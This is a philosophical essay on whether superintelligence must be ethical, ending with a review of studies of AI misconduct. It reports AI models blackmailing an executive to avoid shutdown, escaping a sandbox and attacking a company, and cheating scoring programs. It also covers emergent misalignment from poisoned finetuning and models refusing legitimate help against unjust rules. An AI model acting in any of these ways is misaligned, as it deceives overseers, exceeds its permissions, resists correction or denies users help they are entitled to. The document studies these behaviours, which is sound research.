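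People sometimes change their final goals. Dung suggests that people's real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they never revise. This is doubtful, because hunger strikers override the drive for food for something they care about more. Häggström gives a better explanation, that people do not know clearly what they want, so they try out different ways of living and are easy for others to influence. A machine with one clear goal would be more like a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose. On this account, people change their goals partly because they are confused, and a more intelligent being might not be.

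The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maximizer couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that switched goals for this reason would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This answer makes it true by definition that no agent gives up a final goal for a worthier one, so it cannot be evidence about how real machines will behave. Häggström admits that his answer is somewhat circular, since it assumes that machines can have stable final goals.

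An AGI might not have a single final goal. Like people, it might have partly conflicting aims and sort them out by reflection, in which case the calculation about paperclips would not describe it. Even so, reflection might not make it good. The man brought up to make paperclips might decide, after years of thought, to make money instead, and some people become fanatics after long reflection.

Häggström credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with the idea of picturing an agent that revises its goals as following a path through the space of possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis is true, such paths can end almost anywhere. If moral truths necessarily motivate whoever knows them, as in Häggström's 2018 argument from internalism, all the paths end at the true morality. There might also be a moderate number of end points, some good and some terrible. The agent's initial goals would then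 matter a great deal, and its designers would have to choose goals from which reflection leads to a good end point.

Müller and Cannon consider whether a superintelligence might see that its goals were wrong and lack the motivation to pursue better ones. They accept that this might be possible, but think that anyone who relies on it must argue for it, and that the case for existential risk would then no longer need the orthogonality thesis. They may be right about that case. But their concession matters more to the goodness claim than the dispute about what "intelligence" means, because the goodness claim is false if an AGI could understand that it ought to phone the families and have no motive to do it.

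Some writers avoid the problem by making ethics part of intelligence. *The Superwisdom Thesis*, an essay on an internet forum, holds that intelligence by definition includes telling better from worse. Morari, in *Intelligence Entails Ethics*, calls the paperclip maximizer a logical contradiction. A commenter on the forum essay replied that a superintelligence could recognize elegance without valuing it. Redefining intelligence would not make anyone safer, since a machine that planned superbly but had no ethics could still turn people into paperclips.

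### Learning ethics along with everything else

In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), the philosopher Peter Railton suggests that sensitivity to ethical concerns may share a root with the capacity to respond to evidence. This sensitivity is a reliable capacity to detect the ethically relevant features of a situation and respond to them appropriately. If Railton is right, engineers could not easily remove it from a highly intelligent system without damaging the system's capacity to respond to evidence.

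The pharmacy system shows how this might work. To get a frightened father to bring his daughter in for a blood test, it has to work out what he believes, what he is afraid of and what he would want to know. It needs the same understanding to see that keeping quiet about the overdose would wrong him. A system without this understanding would be worse at both ethics and running a pharmacy.

In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton (2025) conclude that people's moral capacities are part of their general problem-solving skills. As children grow, they learn to see a situation from several points of view, predict the results of actions, plan with others and ask for reasons. They need these abilities for morality and for almost everything else. From the age of three or four, children in a range of cultures begin to resist when adults ask them to do things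 they see as harmful or unfair. In adult brains, moral thinking overlaps with general-purpose faculties.

Dung replies that all this concerns ability, while the orthogonality thesis concerns goals. A superintelligence might be the best ethicist in the world, because it learned ethics along with everything else, and still want only to make paperclips. A fraudster who phones the same father also has to understand his fears in order to deceive him.

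Railton could answer that Dung has left out half of the capacity, which is responding appropriately to moral claims as well as detecting them. A system that reliably responded appropriately to the father's claim to be told would tell him. The main dispute is then whether a system that can detect such claims will also respond to them appropriately, and the evidence is much better for detection. It is easy to see why a good planner must understand what other people want, but harder to see why it must give that any weight. Dung notes that Railton draws partly on cognitive deficits in psychopaths. But psychopaths seem to know most of what other people know about right and wrong, so they may be a better example of detection without appropriate response.

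Chai and Railton do not expect capable machines to be good automatically. Over a long period, human evolution favoured emotions such as concern for others. AI systems have no such history, although they learn from data that people produced. Chai and Railton therefore want AI agents to have something like an upbringing, in which they practise responding to ethical considerations. Such an upbringing would be unnecessary if intelligence were enough to make an agent good.

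Another argument is that machines have a reason to accept moral rules whatever their goals are. Almost any agent needs security, freedom and resources to pursue its goals, and a society in which agents keep agreements and don't attack one another provides these. AI agents would have as much reason as people to stop a single superintelligence from dominating everyone. In some experiments, groups of AI agents have learned to cooperate and share common resources without being programmed to.

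This is a good reason for many agents in many situations, but it holds only while cooperation serves their goals. Bostrom considers a machine that wants to calculate digits of pi and treats people well because this helps it to do so. If it came to expect that destroying humanity would let it calculate more digits, it would turn on people at once. Until then, it would act well without caring about people, like Kant's shopkeeper, who charges fair prices for the sake of his business. But unlike the shopkeeper, who continues to need customers, a superintelligence that no one could threaten might not need anybody.

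### Making a complicated goal coherent

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, begins with the paperclip maximizer, whose goal is not fully specified. The goal leaves open whether staples count as paperclips, and whether a clip counts if it is 20 nanometres long, if it is so weak that it snaps when anyone uses it, or if it will never hold paper because the machine has turned all the paper, and everyone who might have used it, into more clips. Programmers could not answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal was.

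It is hard to see how intelligence could limit what an agent will want. To learn that one goal is better than another, an agent seems to need a standard for comparing them, and that standard then looks like its real final goal. Yet people do seem to learn what they want. When Dickens's miser Scrooge comes to prefer good cheer to money, he could be said to have gained a new final goal or to have found out what happiness really involves. Petersen doubts that there is a sharp line between the two. He suggests that an agent can learn its goals by adjusting its goals, beliefs and plans until they are coherent, without treating any of them as fixed. Coherence is a standard for judging goals, but it is too formal to be a goal itself.

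From here Petersen argues, roughly, as follows:

1. A superintelligence has to learn any complicated final goal.
2. The best way to learn it is to make its goals, beliefs and plans coherent.
3. This requires coherence over time, so that the agent does not work against its own future self.
4. For software that can copy, divide and rewrite itself, there is no sharp line between its future self and a descendant, or between its past self and its designers.
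5. Its designers in turn inherited goals from other people, so there is no sharp line between their goals and everyone else's.
6. So a superintelligence will try to make everyone's goals coherent, and that is, or is very close to, ethical reasoning.

The philosopher Sharon Street's example of Hortense supports the step about time. Like Parfit's man, Hortense doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, so she saves money by booking an operation without proper anaesthetic for next Tuesday. But she knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she might have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. She seems more like two people in conflict than one person with an odd preference.

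The step from designers to everyone is much weaker. Even if the boundary between self and other is vague, some cases are clear. A superintelligence might be unsure whether a heavily modified copy was still itself and have no doubt that a stranger was somebody else. It could cooperate fully with its copies and treat the stranger as raw material. Petersen considers a mad scientist who builds a paperclip maximizer to take revenge on her first boss, at an office supply store. He thinks the machine would look beyond her goals to the wider human goals behind them, but it could just as well learn exactly what she wanted and carry it out.

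Petersen acknowledges another gap in his argument. Engineers might specify a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, so that the machine had nothing to learn about its goal. Petersen writes that if a goal that simple could drive a superintelligence, "we would still be in serious trouble". He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent, partly because his argument depends on several claims all being true. Five premises, each 79 per cent likely given the ones before, have only about a 31 per cent chance of all being true. In *Machines learning values* (2020), Petersen still treats how any system could learn its final values as a philosophical problem.

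Thirty per cent is high enough to affect how much people should spend on AI safety, which was Petersen's main concern, but it is little reassurance to anyone who needs every superintelligence to be good.

### Whether acting at all commits an agent to morality

Petersen mentions a more ambitious tradition, which goes back to Kant and holds that simply being a coherent agent is enough to make one ethical. Its best-known recent defender is Christine Korsgaard. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she begins with the same ability to step back from one's inclinations that Sparks asks of a good AGI. Roughly, her argument is:

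1. A reflective agent does not simply act on an impulse. It has to endorse the impulse as a reason.
2. What it can endorse depends on how it thinks of itself, for example as a parent or a pharmacist.
3. Such roles give it reasons only because it is a being that needs reasons to act, so it has to value being such a being.
4. Reasons are public, in the sense that whatever gives one person a reason can give others a reason too.
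5. So it has to value other reflective beings as well, which is the basis of morality.

If this argument works, even a machine built to make paperclips is committed to respecting people once it acts for reasons. The philosopher Allan Gibbard objected that the cruel Roman emperor Caligula could aim to maximize suffering and still be thoroughly coherent. This Caligula could value his own capacity for reflection and deny that he had to value anyone else's. The claim that reasons are public is meant to rule him out, but critics find it the hardest part of the argument to accept.

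David Enoch's objection is more general. *Shmagency revisited* (Enoch, 2011) describes constitutivism as a family of views that try to find the source of norms in what it is to be an agent. *Agency, shmagency* (Enoch, 2006) imagines a "shmagent", which is as much like an agent as possible but lacks whatever feature is supposed to commit agents to morality. If someone tells a shmagent that it cannot really act unless it respects others, it can reply that it is happy not to act and will go on doing what it does instead. *New Shmagency Worries* illustrates this with an invented game, "shmess", which is like chess with different rules. The rules of chess bind whoever plays it, but they don't give anyone a reason to play chess rather than shmess.

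Constitutivists have replied to the "shmagency" objection. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency can give agents reasons even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) holds that philosophers have greatly overestimated the objection because both sides have misunderstood what gives the norms of agency their authority.

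These replies may well be enough to defend the view about human beings, who can hardly stop being agents. They help much less with machines, because engineers can choose what to build. Suppose the pharmacy system orders stock, fills in reports and anticipates inspections, but never considers whether its inclinations are good reasons. Korsgaard could say that it doesn't really act, but the families would still not get a phone call.

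Being an agent in Korsgaard's full sense would not be enough either. Human beings are agents, and they often do what they know is wrong. Korsgaard's argument is about what an agent is committed to, and agents can break their commitments. If she is right, a wicked superintelligence would be at odds with itself, as Martin is when he alters the record, but this conflict does not stop Martin and need not stop the superintelligence.

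### Whether any reward can train a general intelligence

Dung suggests a different way to test the orthogonality thesis. To refute it, someone would have to show that an agent needs particular goals to have or learn certain abilities. The way developers train many AI systems gives some reason to think that an agent does not need particular goals for this.

In a standard version of reinforcement learning, designers specify a reward, and the system looks for the way of behaving π that maximizes

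J(π) = E[Σ_t γ^t · r_t]

where r_t is the reward at step t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learning procedure improves J whatever r happens to be. Designers could reward a pharmacy system for every error it disclosed, or reverse the sign and reward it for every error it hid. Either system would have to learn which mistakes matter, who would notice them and what people do when they find out.

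Dung argues that when a system is trained with rewards, the reward corresponds to a final goal and skill at collecting it corresponds to intelligence. The two vary independently, at least in narrow tasks. Systems can become extremely good at maximizing rewards that make no sense. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a system on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for its score. It learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly, instead of finishing the race.

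A system's reward may not be its goal. A system rewarded for disclosing errors might come to care about disclosure or about pleasing whoever gave the rewards, and it would behave the same way in either case until the two goals conflicted. This makes goals harder to predict, but it does not make them depend on intelligence. Dung's argument needs only a minimal notion of a goal, as whatever best describes the pattern in a system's behaviour.

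Dung leaves open whether designers can train broad ability, and not just skill at a game, using any reward they choose. Some rewards are too rare for a system to learn from. A machine rewarded only for curing cancer, for example, would probably never receive the reward and so never begin to learn. Perhaps learning medicine, law and diplomacy together requires a special kind of reward. If so, great ability would indirectly limit the goals a system could have.

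Current language models complicate the matter because they get most of their breadth of ability from predicting text, before any reinforcement learning. Some philosophers deny that a system that learns only from examples can have goals at all, and Dung accepts that the argument may not extend to such systems. The two-stage method may favour orthogonality, since developers can take an already knowledgeable model and train it further with many different rewards. But people wrote the text, and a model trained to predict it may have picked up a tendency to behave decently that later training has to overcome. Experiments that change a capable model's conduct through further training are better evidence on this question than any argument from the concept of intelligence.

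Even if only some rewards can produce a general intelligence, those rewards need not be moral. They would presumably have to be frequent and depend on success at many tasks, and profit meets both conditions. A system that learned to maximize a company's profits might become expert in medicine, law and psychology, and use all three to hide the harm the company did from the families affected.

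## What present AI systems know about right and wrong and what they do

Lazar holds that analytical competence (understanding moral reasons) and practical competence (being disposed to act on them) can each exist without the other. Martin, who knows what he owes the family but alters the record anyway, has analytical competence but lacks practical competence. Other people are very bad at moral argument but reliably do the right thing. Reasoning can even interfere with acting well. The philosopher Bernard Williams said that a man has "one thought too many" if he stops to work out whether he may save his wife before a stranger.

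Most tests of language models measure only analytical competence, and the best models do about as well as people on written cases. To find out whether a machine can have one kind of competence without the other, researchers have to measure both in the same system, preferably for the same act.

### Cheating, and what models say about it

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave models programming and research tasks that a program scored automatically. OpenAI's o3 sometimes cheated. When asked to make a piece of software run faster, for example, it rewrote the timer so that the result always looked fast. It cheated in about 30 per cent of runs on one set of research tasks, but in fewer than 1 per cent on a larger set of software tasks. METR then asked o3 ten times whether its behaviour matched what the user had intended, and it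 answered no each time.

This is good evidence that o3's cheating did not come from misunderstanding the task. It is weaker evidence of moral knowledge, because knowing that users don't want something is different from judging it wrong. The question may also have hinted at the answer, since people seldom ask whether you did what they wanted unless they suspect you didn't.

Later models have been less frank. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which covered five models. Each had to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer network. The models were allowed to hack, but only within stated limits, and AISI counted any step outside those limits as cheating. All five cheated. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports rates from 7.8 per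 cent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, over 475 runs each. The true rates could be higher, because another LLM checked the runs for cheating and may have missed some.

When AISI asked the models about what they had done, they called it wrong less than half the time. They often admitted the action but described it as allowed, and AISI thinks some may have misunderstood the rules. Models that misunderstood the rules were not acting against what they knew. But AISI also found runs in which a model considered in its written reasoning whether a step would be cheating and then took it, and others in which a model considered the same question and held back.

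Agents also do this outside such tests. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved some deception as well as overreach. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scoring program.

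### Blackmail with a stated objection

The clearest cases of a model calling an act wrong and then doing it come from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which tested 16 models from several developers. Each model was put in charge of email at a fictional company, where it could learn from the messages that an executive was having an affair and was going to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then sent the threat. Telling the models not to do such things lowered the rate but did not eliminate it.

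Critics object that the scenario leaves a model little else to do. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Lynch accepts that the researchers closed off other options until the harmful one looked best, but points out that a model could always have accepted being replaced. Both points seem right. The 96 per cent figure is almost no evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. But a few clear cases, even in a contrived situation, are enough to show that a system can call an act wrong and still do it.

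In the same study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of runs when it wrote that it believed the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent when it wrote that it was probably being tested. This result is harder to interpret. The model may have behaved better because it thought somebody was watching, or the runs in which it was suspicious may have differed in some other way. Either way, good conduct in a test is weaker evidence of good conduct elsewhere if the model can recognise the test.

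### Narrow training with broad effects

Small changes in training can also change a model's conduct a great deal. In a paper published in *Nature* in January 2026, Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security holes and didn't tell the user. None of the examples mentioned ethics. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of these questions, it gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. They called the effect emergent misalignment.

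As a control, the researchers trained another copy on the same insecure code, but the user in each example asked for it in order to teach a class on computer security. That copy did not go bad, so the code alone does not explain why the bad conduct spread. The copy that did go bad seems to have learned something like the lesson that the assistant harms people who trust it, which it could hardly have learned unless it could tell harming someone from helping a teacher. Its grasp of right and wrong may have let the bad conduct generalise. Much as Aristotle's doctors know disease by knowing health, a model that has learned what a decent assistant would do has also learned what an indecent one would do.

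However, training changed the models' answers as well as their code, and Betley and colleagues mostly measured the answers. Martin would still give the right answer in an ethics exam, but the retrained model often gave the wrong one, so this is not simply a case of knowing what is right and not doing it.

Later work suggests that the effect is not limited to GPT-4o or insecure code. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that contaminating 1 to 5 per cent of the training data was enough to cause dishonesty across several domains. An Anthropic study from August 2026, *training a misaligned reward seeker*, is closer to how companies make their models. The researchers trained a large model by reinforcement learning on many of the company's own tasks, choosing ones where a model could get the reward by cheating. They consider this a plausible picture of what would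 happen if a developer made no serious effort to prevent cheating. The model learned to cheat, and according to Faisal the habit carried over into more serious misconduct. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* used 8,993 tasks to study whether low-harm cheating in training leads to cheating when the stakes are high.

An earlier Anthropic study, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the wider misconduct, although the model still learned to cheat. This agrees with the result about the security class. How an act affects a model's later conduct seems to depend on whether the model has reason to regard the act as wrong.

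### Whether abler models cheat less

The most recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and records how often they cheat. Faisal describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

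| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6 |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6 to 44.1 |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8 |

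Chance could explain the small differences in the table, but not the gap between the top and the bottom. The error range for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so it may not cheat less than Gemini 4 Neon.

Some of the world's most capable models are at the top of the table, with low rates of cheating. They have the skill to find holes in a scoring program, so their low rates do not come from an inability to cheat. But the table cannot show whether greater intelligence makes models behave better, because the companies with the most capable models also have the most money to spend on training them not to cheat. AISI looked for a trend with ability among its five models and found none. OpenAI's three models, from oldest to newest, cheated in 14.1, 11.4 and 12.6 per cent of runs, but with 475 runs each, these differences could easily be due to chance. AISI concluded that cheating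 depends substantially on how a developer trains a model, not just on how capable the model is.

The rate also depends on the task. Anthropic's models do well in Gray Swan's scenarios, but *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes METR as finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts on an early version of one set of programming tasks. The model used elaborate methods to steal the marking scheme. It would therefore be rash to treat even a rate of 0.8 per cent across 25 scenarios as a measure of the model's honesty in general.

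### Refusing to help break a bad rule

A model can also fail by being too obedient. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested what models do when a user wants help getting round a rule that does not deserve to be followed, such as a housing policy that discriminates against families or a workplace rule that the employer changed retroactively. They generated 1,290 cases. In most of them, an illegitimate authority had imposed the rule, its content was unjust or absurd, somebody was applying it unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. The rest were controls, in which the rule was fair and a good adviser would decline to help. An LLM classified the answers of 18 model versions from seven families.

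The models gave usable help in only 24.6 per cent of the cases with a flawed rule. In the other 75.4 per cent they refused outright or offered sympathy and general information that did not solve the problem. They helped in 4.2 per cent of the control cases, so the flaw made only a small difference. Some of the flawed-rule cases required information that could itself be dangerous, but when Pattison and colleagues excluded these, the models still refused 59.6 per cent of the time.

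An LLM classified 56.5 per cent of the refusals as ones in which the model had discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed. These include cases where the model decided that the rule was fine, and when two people checked a sample, they found that the LLM had counted too many. The figure is therefore not the share of refusals in which the model saw that the rule was unjust and enforced it anyway.

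The published figures imply that the models, taken together, helped in about 26 per cent of the cases where they had discussed the flaw and about 23 per cent of the cases where they had not. Thinking about whether a rule deserved compliance therefore had almost no bearing on whether they complied, which suggests that the discussion did not determine their answers.

Grok 4 helped in 58 per cent of the cases with a flawed rule, but it also helped in 33.5 per cent of the control cases, which shows permissiveness rather than good judgement. Five versions of GPT-5.4 helped in between 7.7 and 10.8 per cent of the flawed-rule cases, and letting the standard version reason first made no difference. Claude and Gemini distinguished the two kinds of case better, though neither did it well.

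In the control cases, the models that refused nearly everything seemed to have practical competence. They did what a good adviser would do, but only because they would have done the same for almost any rule. This is the other half of Lazar's distinction, right action without much understanding, and the action is right only as long as the rules are good.

Some of these refusals may still be sensible. The model has only the user's word that the landlord is discriminating, and a user who wants to get round a fair rule has reason to make it sound unfair. A human adviser can ask to see the lease. Pattison and colleagues chose cases that a reasonable reader would find clearly unjust, but they could not show the model that the user's story was true. About 70 per cent of the answers that gave no help also seemed to mention some harm apart from breaking the rule, such as legal trouble for the user,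 though the human checkers thought this figure was also too high.

### Whether a model's preferences fit together

A model whose choices show no stable pattern may not have values, so it may be wrong to describe it as acting against them. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) gives the full results of the experiment with 100 ladders, each with seven increasingly attractive versions of a statement. For example, if a model would rather have families hear of an overdose within a month than have some other good outcome, it should also prefer their hearing within a day to that outcome.

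For each ladder and each of 30 rival statements, Ajayi and colleagues plotted how often the model chose each of the seven versions. That makes 3,000 curves per model. The score is the percentage of curves that never go down, so a higher score means more coherence. (Lazar's own summary of the work describes it the other way round, as the share of failures.)

| Model | Reasoning off (%) | Reasoning on (%) |
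|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0 | no reasoning mode |
| GLM-4.5 before further training | 10.1 | not tested |

GPT-5.4 scored low even though it agreed with the intended order of the versions 99 per cent of the time when it compared them directly. Size did not help, since the small GPT-5.4 Mini and the very small Llama 3.1 8B both scored higher than the full model. Reasoning before answering helped all three GPT-5.4 models.

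A curve fails the test if it dips even once, even from 50 to 48 per cent, and most of the failing curves did rise overall. A curve that stays flat passes. A flat curve isn't incoherent, because one outcome may be better than every version of another, but it is not much evidence of coherence. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its curves were also unusually flat. In a separate test, only 58 per cent of its comparisons showed a reliable trend across the seven versions, the lowest share of any model. The test may therefore overstate the coherence of Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 80 per cent, and understate that of GPT-5.4, which scored 41 per cent.

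Coherence also varied by subject. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100 per cent on statements about life and species and 47 per cent on statements about religion. Lazar suspects that further training gives a model a steady character only on matters close to what the training covered, and that elsewhere the model falls back on the mix of characters it learned from human writing. Nobody has tested this yet. If it is true, a developer could train a pharmacy system to be perfectly honest about doses and still have little idea how it would handle an unfamiliar conflict between a ward and a supplier.

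### What developers are aiming for

Developers know about the gap between moral theory and conduct, and they disagree about how to close it. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training, Anthropic says that it cares more about Claude's ethical practice than about its theorising. It wants Claude to weigh considerations quickly and sensibly while working, as a decent person with no interest in moral philosophy might. Anthropic explains its reasons at length in the document and relies on few fixed rules. Lazar favours this approach because agents will meet far more situations than anyone can write rules for. Lazar also blames the high refusal rates of OpenAI's models on the Model Spec, the company's statement of how its models should behave, which Lazar thinks makes them too deferential to authority. This is plausible, but the comparison between companies doesn't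 prove it, because Gemini also did comparatively well and Google doesn't publish how it trains Gemini's character.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, puts human control first, ahead of capability, autonomy and finishing the task. It requires a model to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there are no results to judge it by.

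The two documents differ less than this suggests. Anthropic also tells Claude to prioritise not undermining human oversight over its other ethical aims, because training is imperfect and Claude might have bad values without knowing it. It lets Claude refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong, but for now asks it not to report wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation. In the pharmacy, a system that followed this advice could refuse to write a misleading safety report and could argue with the company, but it would probably not phone the families without the company's knowledge. A system that followed Microsoft's draft presumably wouldn't either.

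Part of the gap between what these systems can judge and what they do is therefore deliberate. A hospital might want this gap, because a system that acted on every moral conclusion would be dangerous whenever one was wrong. But the gap makes it harder to tell whether a model that says the families ought to know, and then does not tell them, is indifferent or is doing what its developer asked.

### Why models act against what they say

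This excuse does not cover cheating or blackmail, which no developer wants. The models may have a weak motive to do right, which a stronger push to finish the task often overrides. That would explain their mixed record at least as well as the view that they are amoralists, with no moral motive at all. Amoralism fits the evidence badly, since some of the models that AISI tested considered whether a step would be cheating and then held back, and GPT-6.2 Astra hardly ever cheats. Still, a model might hold back only because it expects to be caught, as Kant's shopkeeper is honest only out of self-interest.

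Many researchers instead blame training that rewarded the wrong thing. If a scoring program gives full marks to a solution that tampers with the timer, training makes tampering more likely, regardless of what the model would say about tampering. This explanation has the best support because it accounts for the large differences between developers and the lack of a trend with ability in AISI's tests, and because Anthropic's researchers deliberately produced the effect by training a model on tasks that rewarded cheating. It explains how the models came to behave as they do, but not what they are like now. Bad rewards could have left a model with a weak moral motive, or taught it to produce moral talk and misconduct separately.

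On a more deflationary view, the stated judgement was never the model's own, because a model asked whether cheating is wrong writes what a decent assistant would write, and this has little to do with whatever selects its actions. Older models provide some evidence for this. *Language Model Moral Competence*, a survey by Lazar's MINT Lab, describes a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 filled in a questionnaire about their moral values and then judged concrete cases. The values the models endorsed explained between 1 and 10 per cent of the variation in their judgements, compared with 17 to 38 per cent for people. The refusals that were unaffected by the model's own discussion of the rule are also some evidence for this view.

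The experiments on insecure code are evidence against the strongest form of this view, that a model's moral understanding is only a way of talking. If that were true, training on the code should have had the same effect whether the code was a betrayal or a teaching aid, but the effects differed greatly. Something in the model responds to the difference and affects what it does later. Its answers to direct questions may still be a poor guide to what it will do.

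Motivational internalists would have to say that a model with no moral motive at all never judged cheating wrong. Experiments could narrow the choice between these explanations. Researchers could tell a model that the owner of the scoring program has permitted a shortcut, which would change only the model's grounds for thinking the shortcut wrong, and keep the reward and the risk of detection the same. If the model then took the shortcut much more often, its judgement had been holding it back. If the rate stayed the same, its remarks about honesty would be as poor a guide to its conduct as Martin's exam answers are to his.
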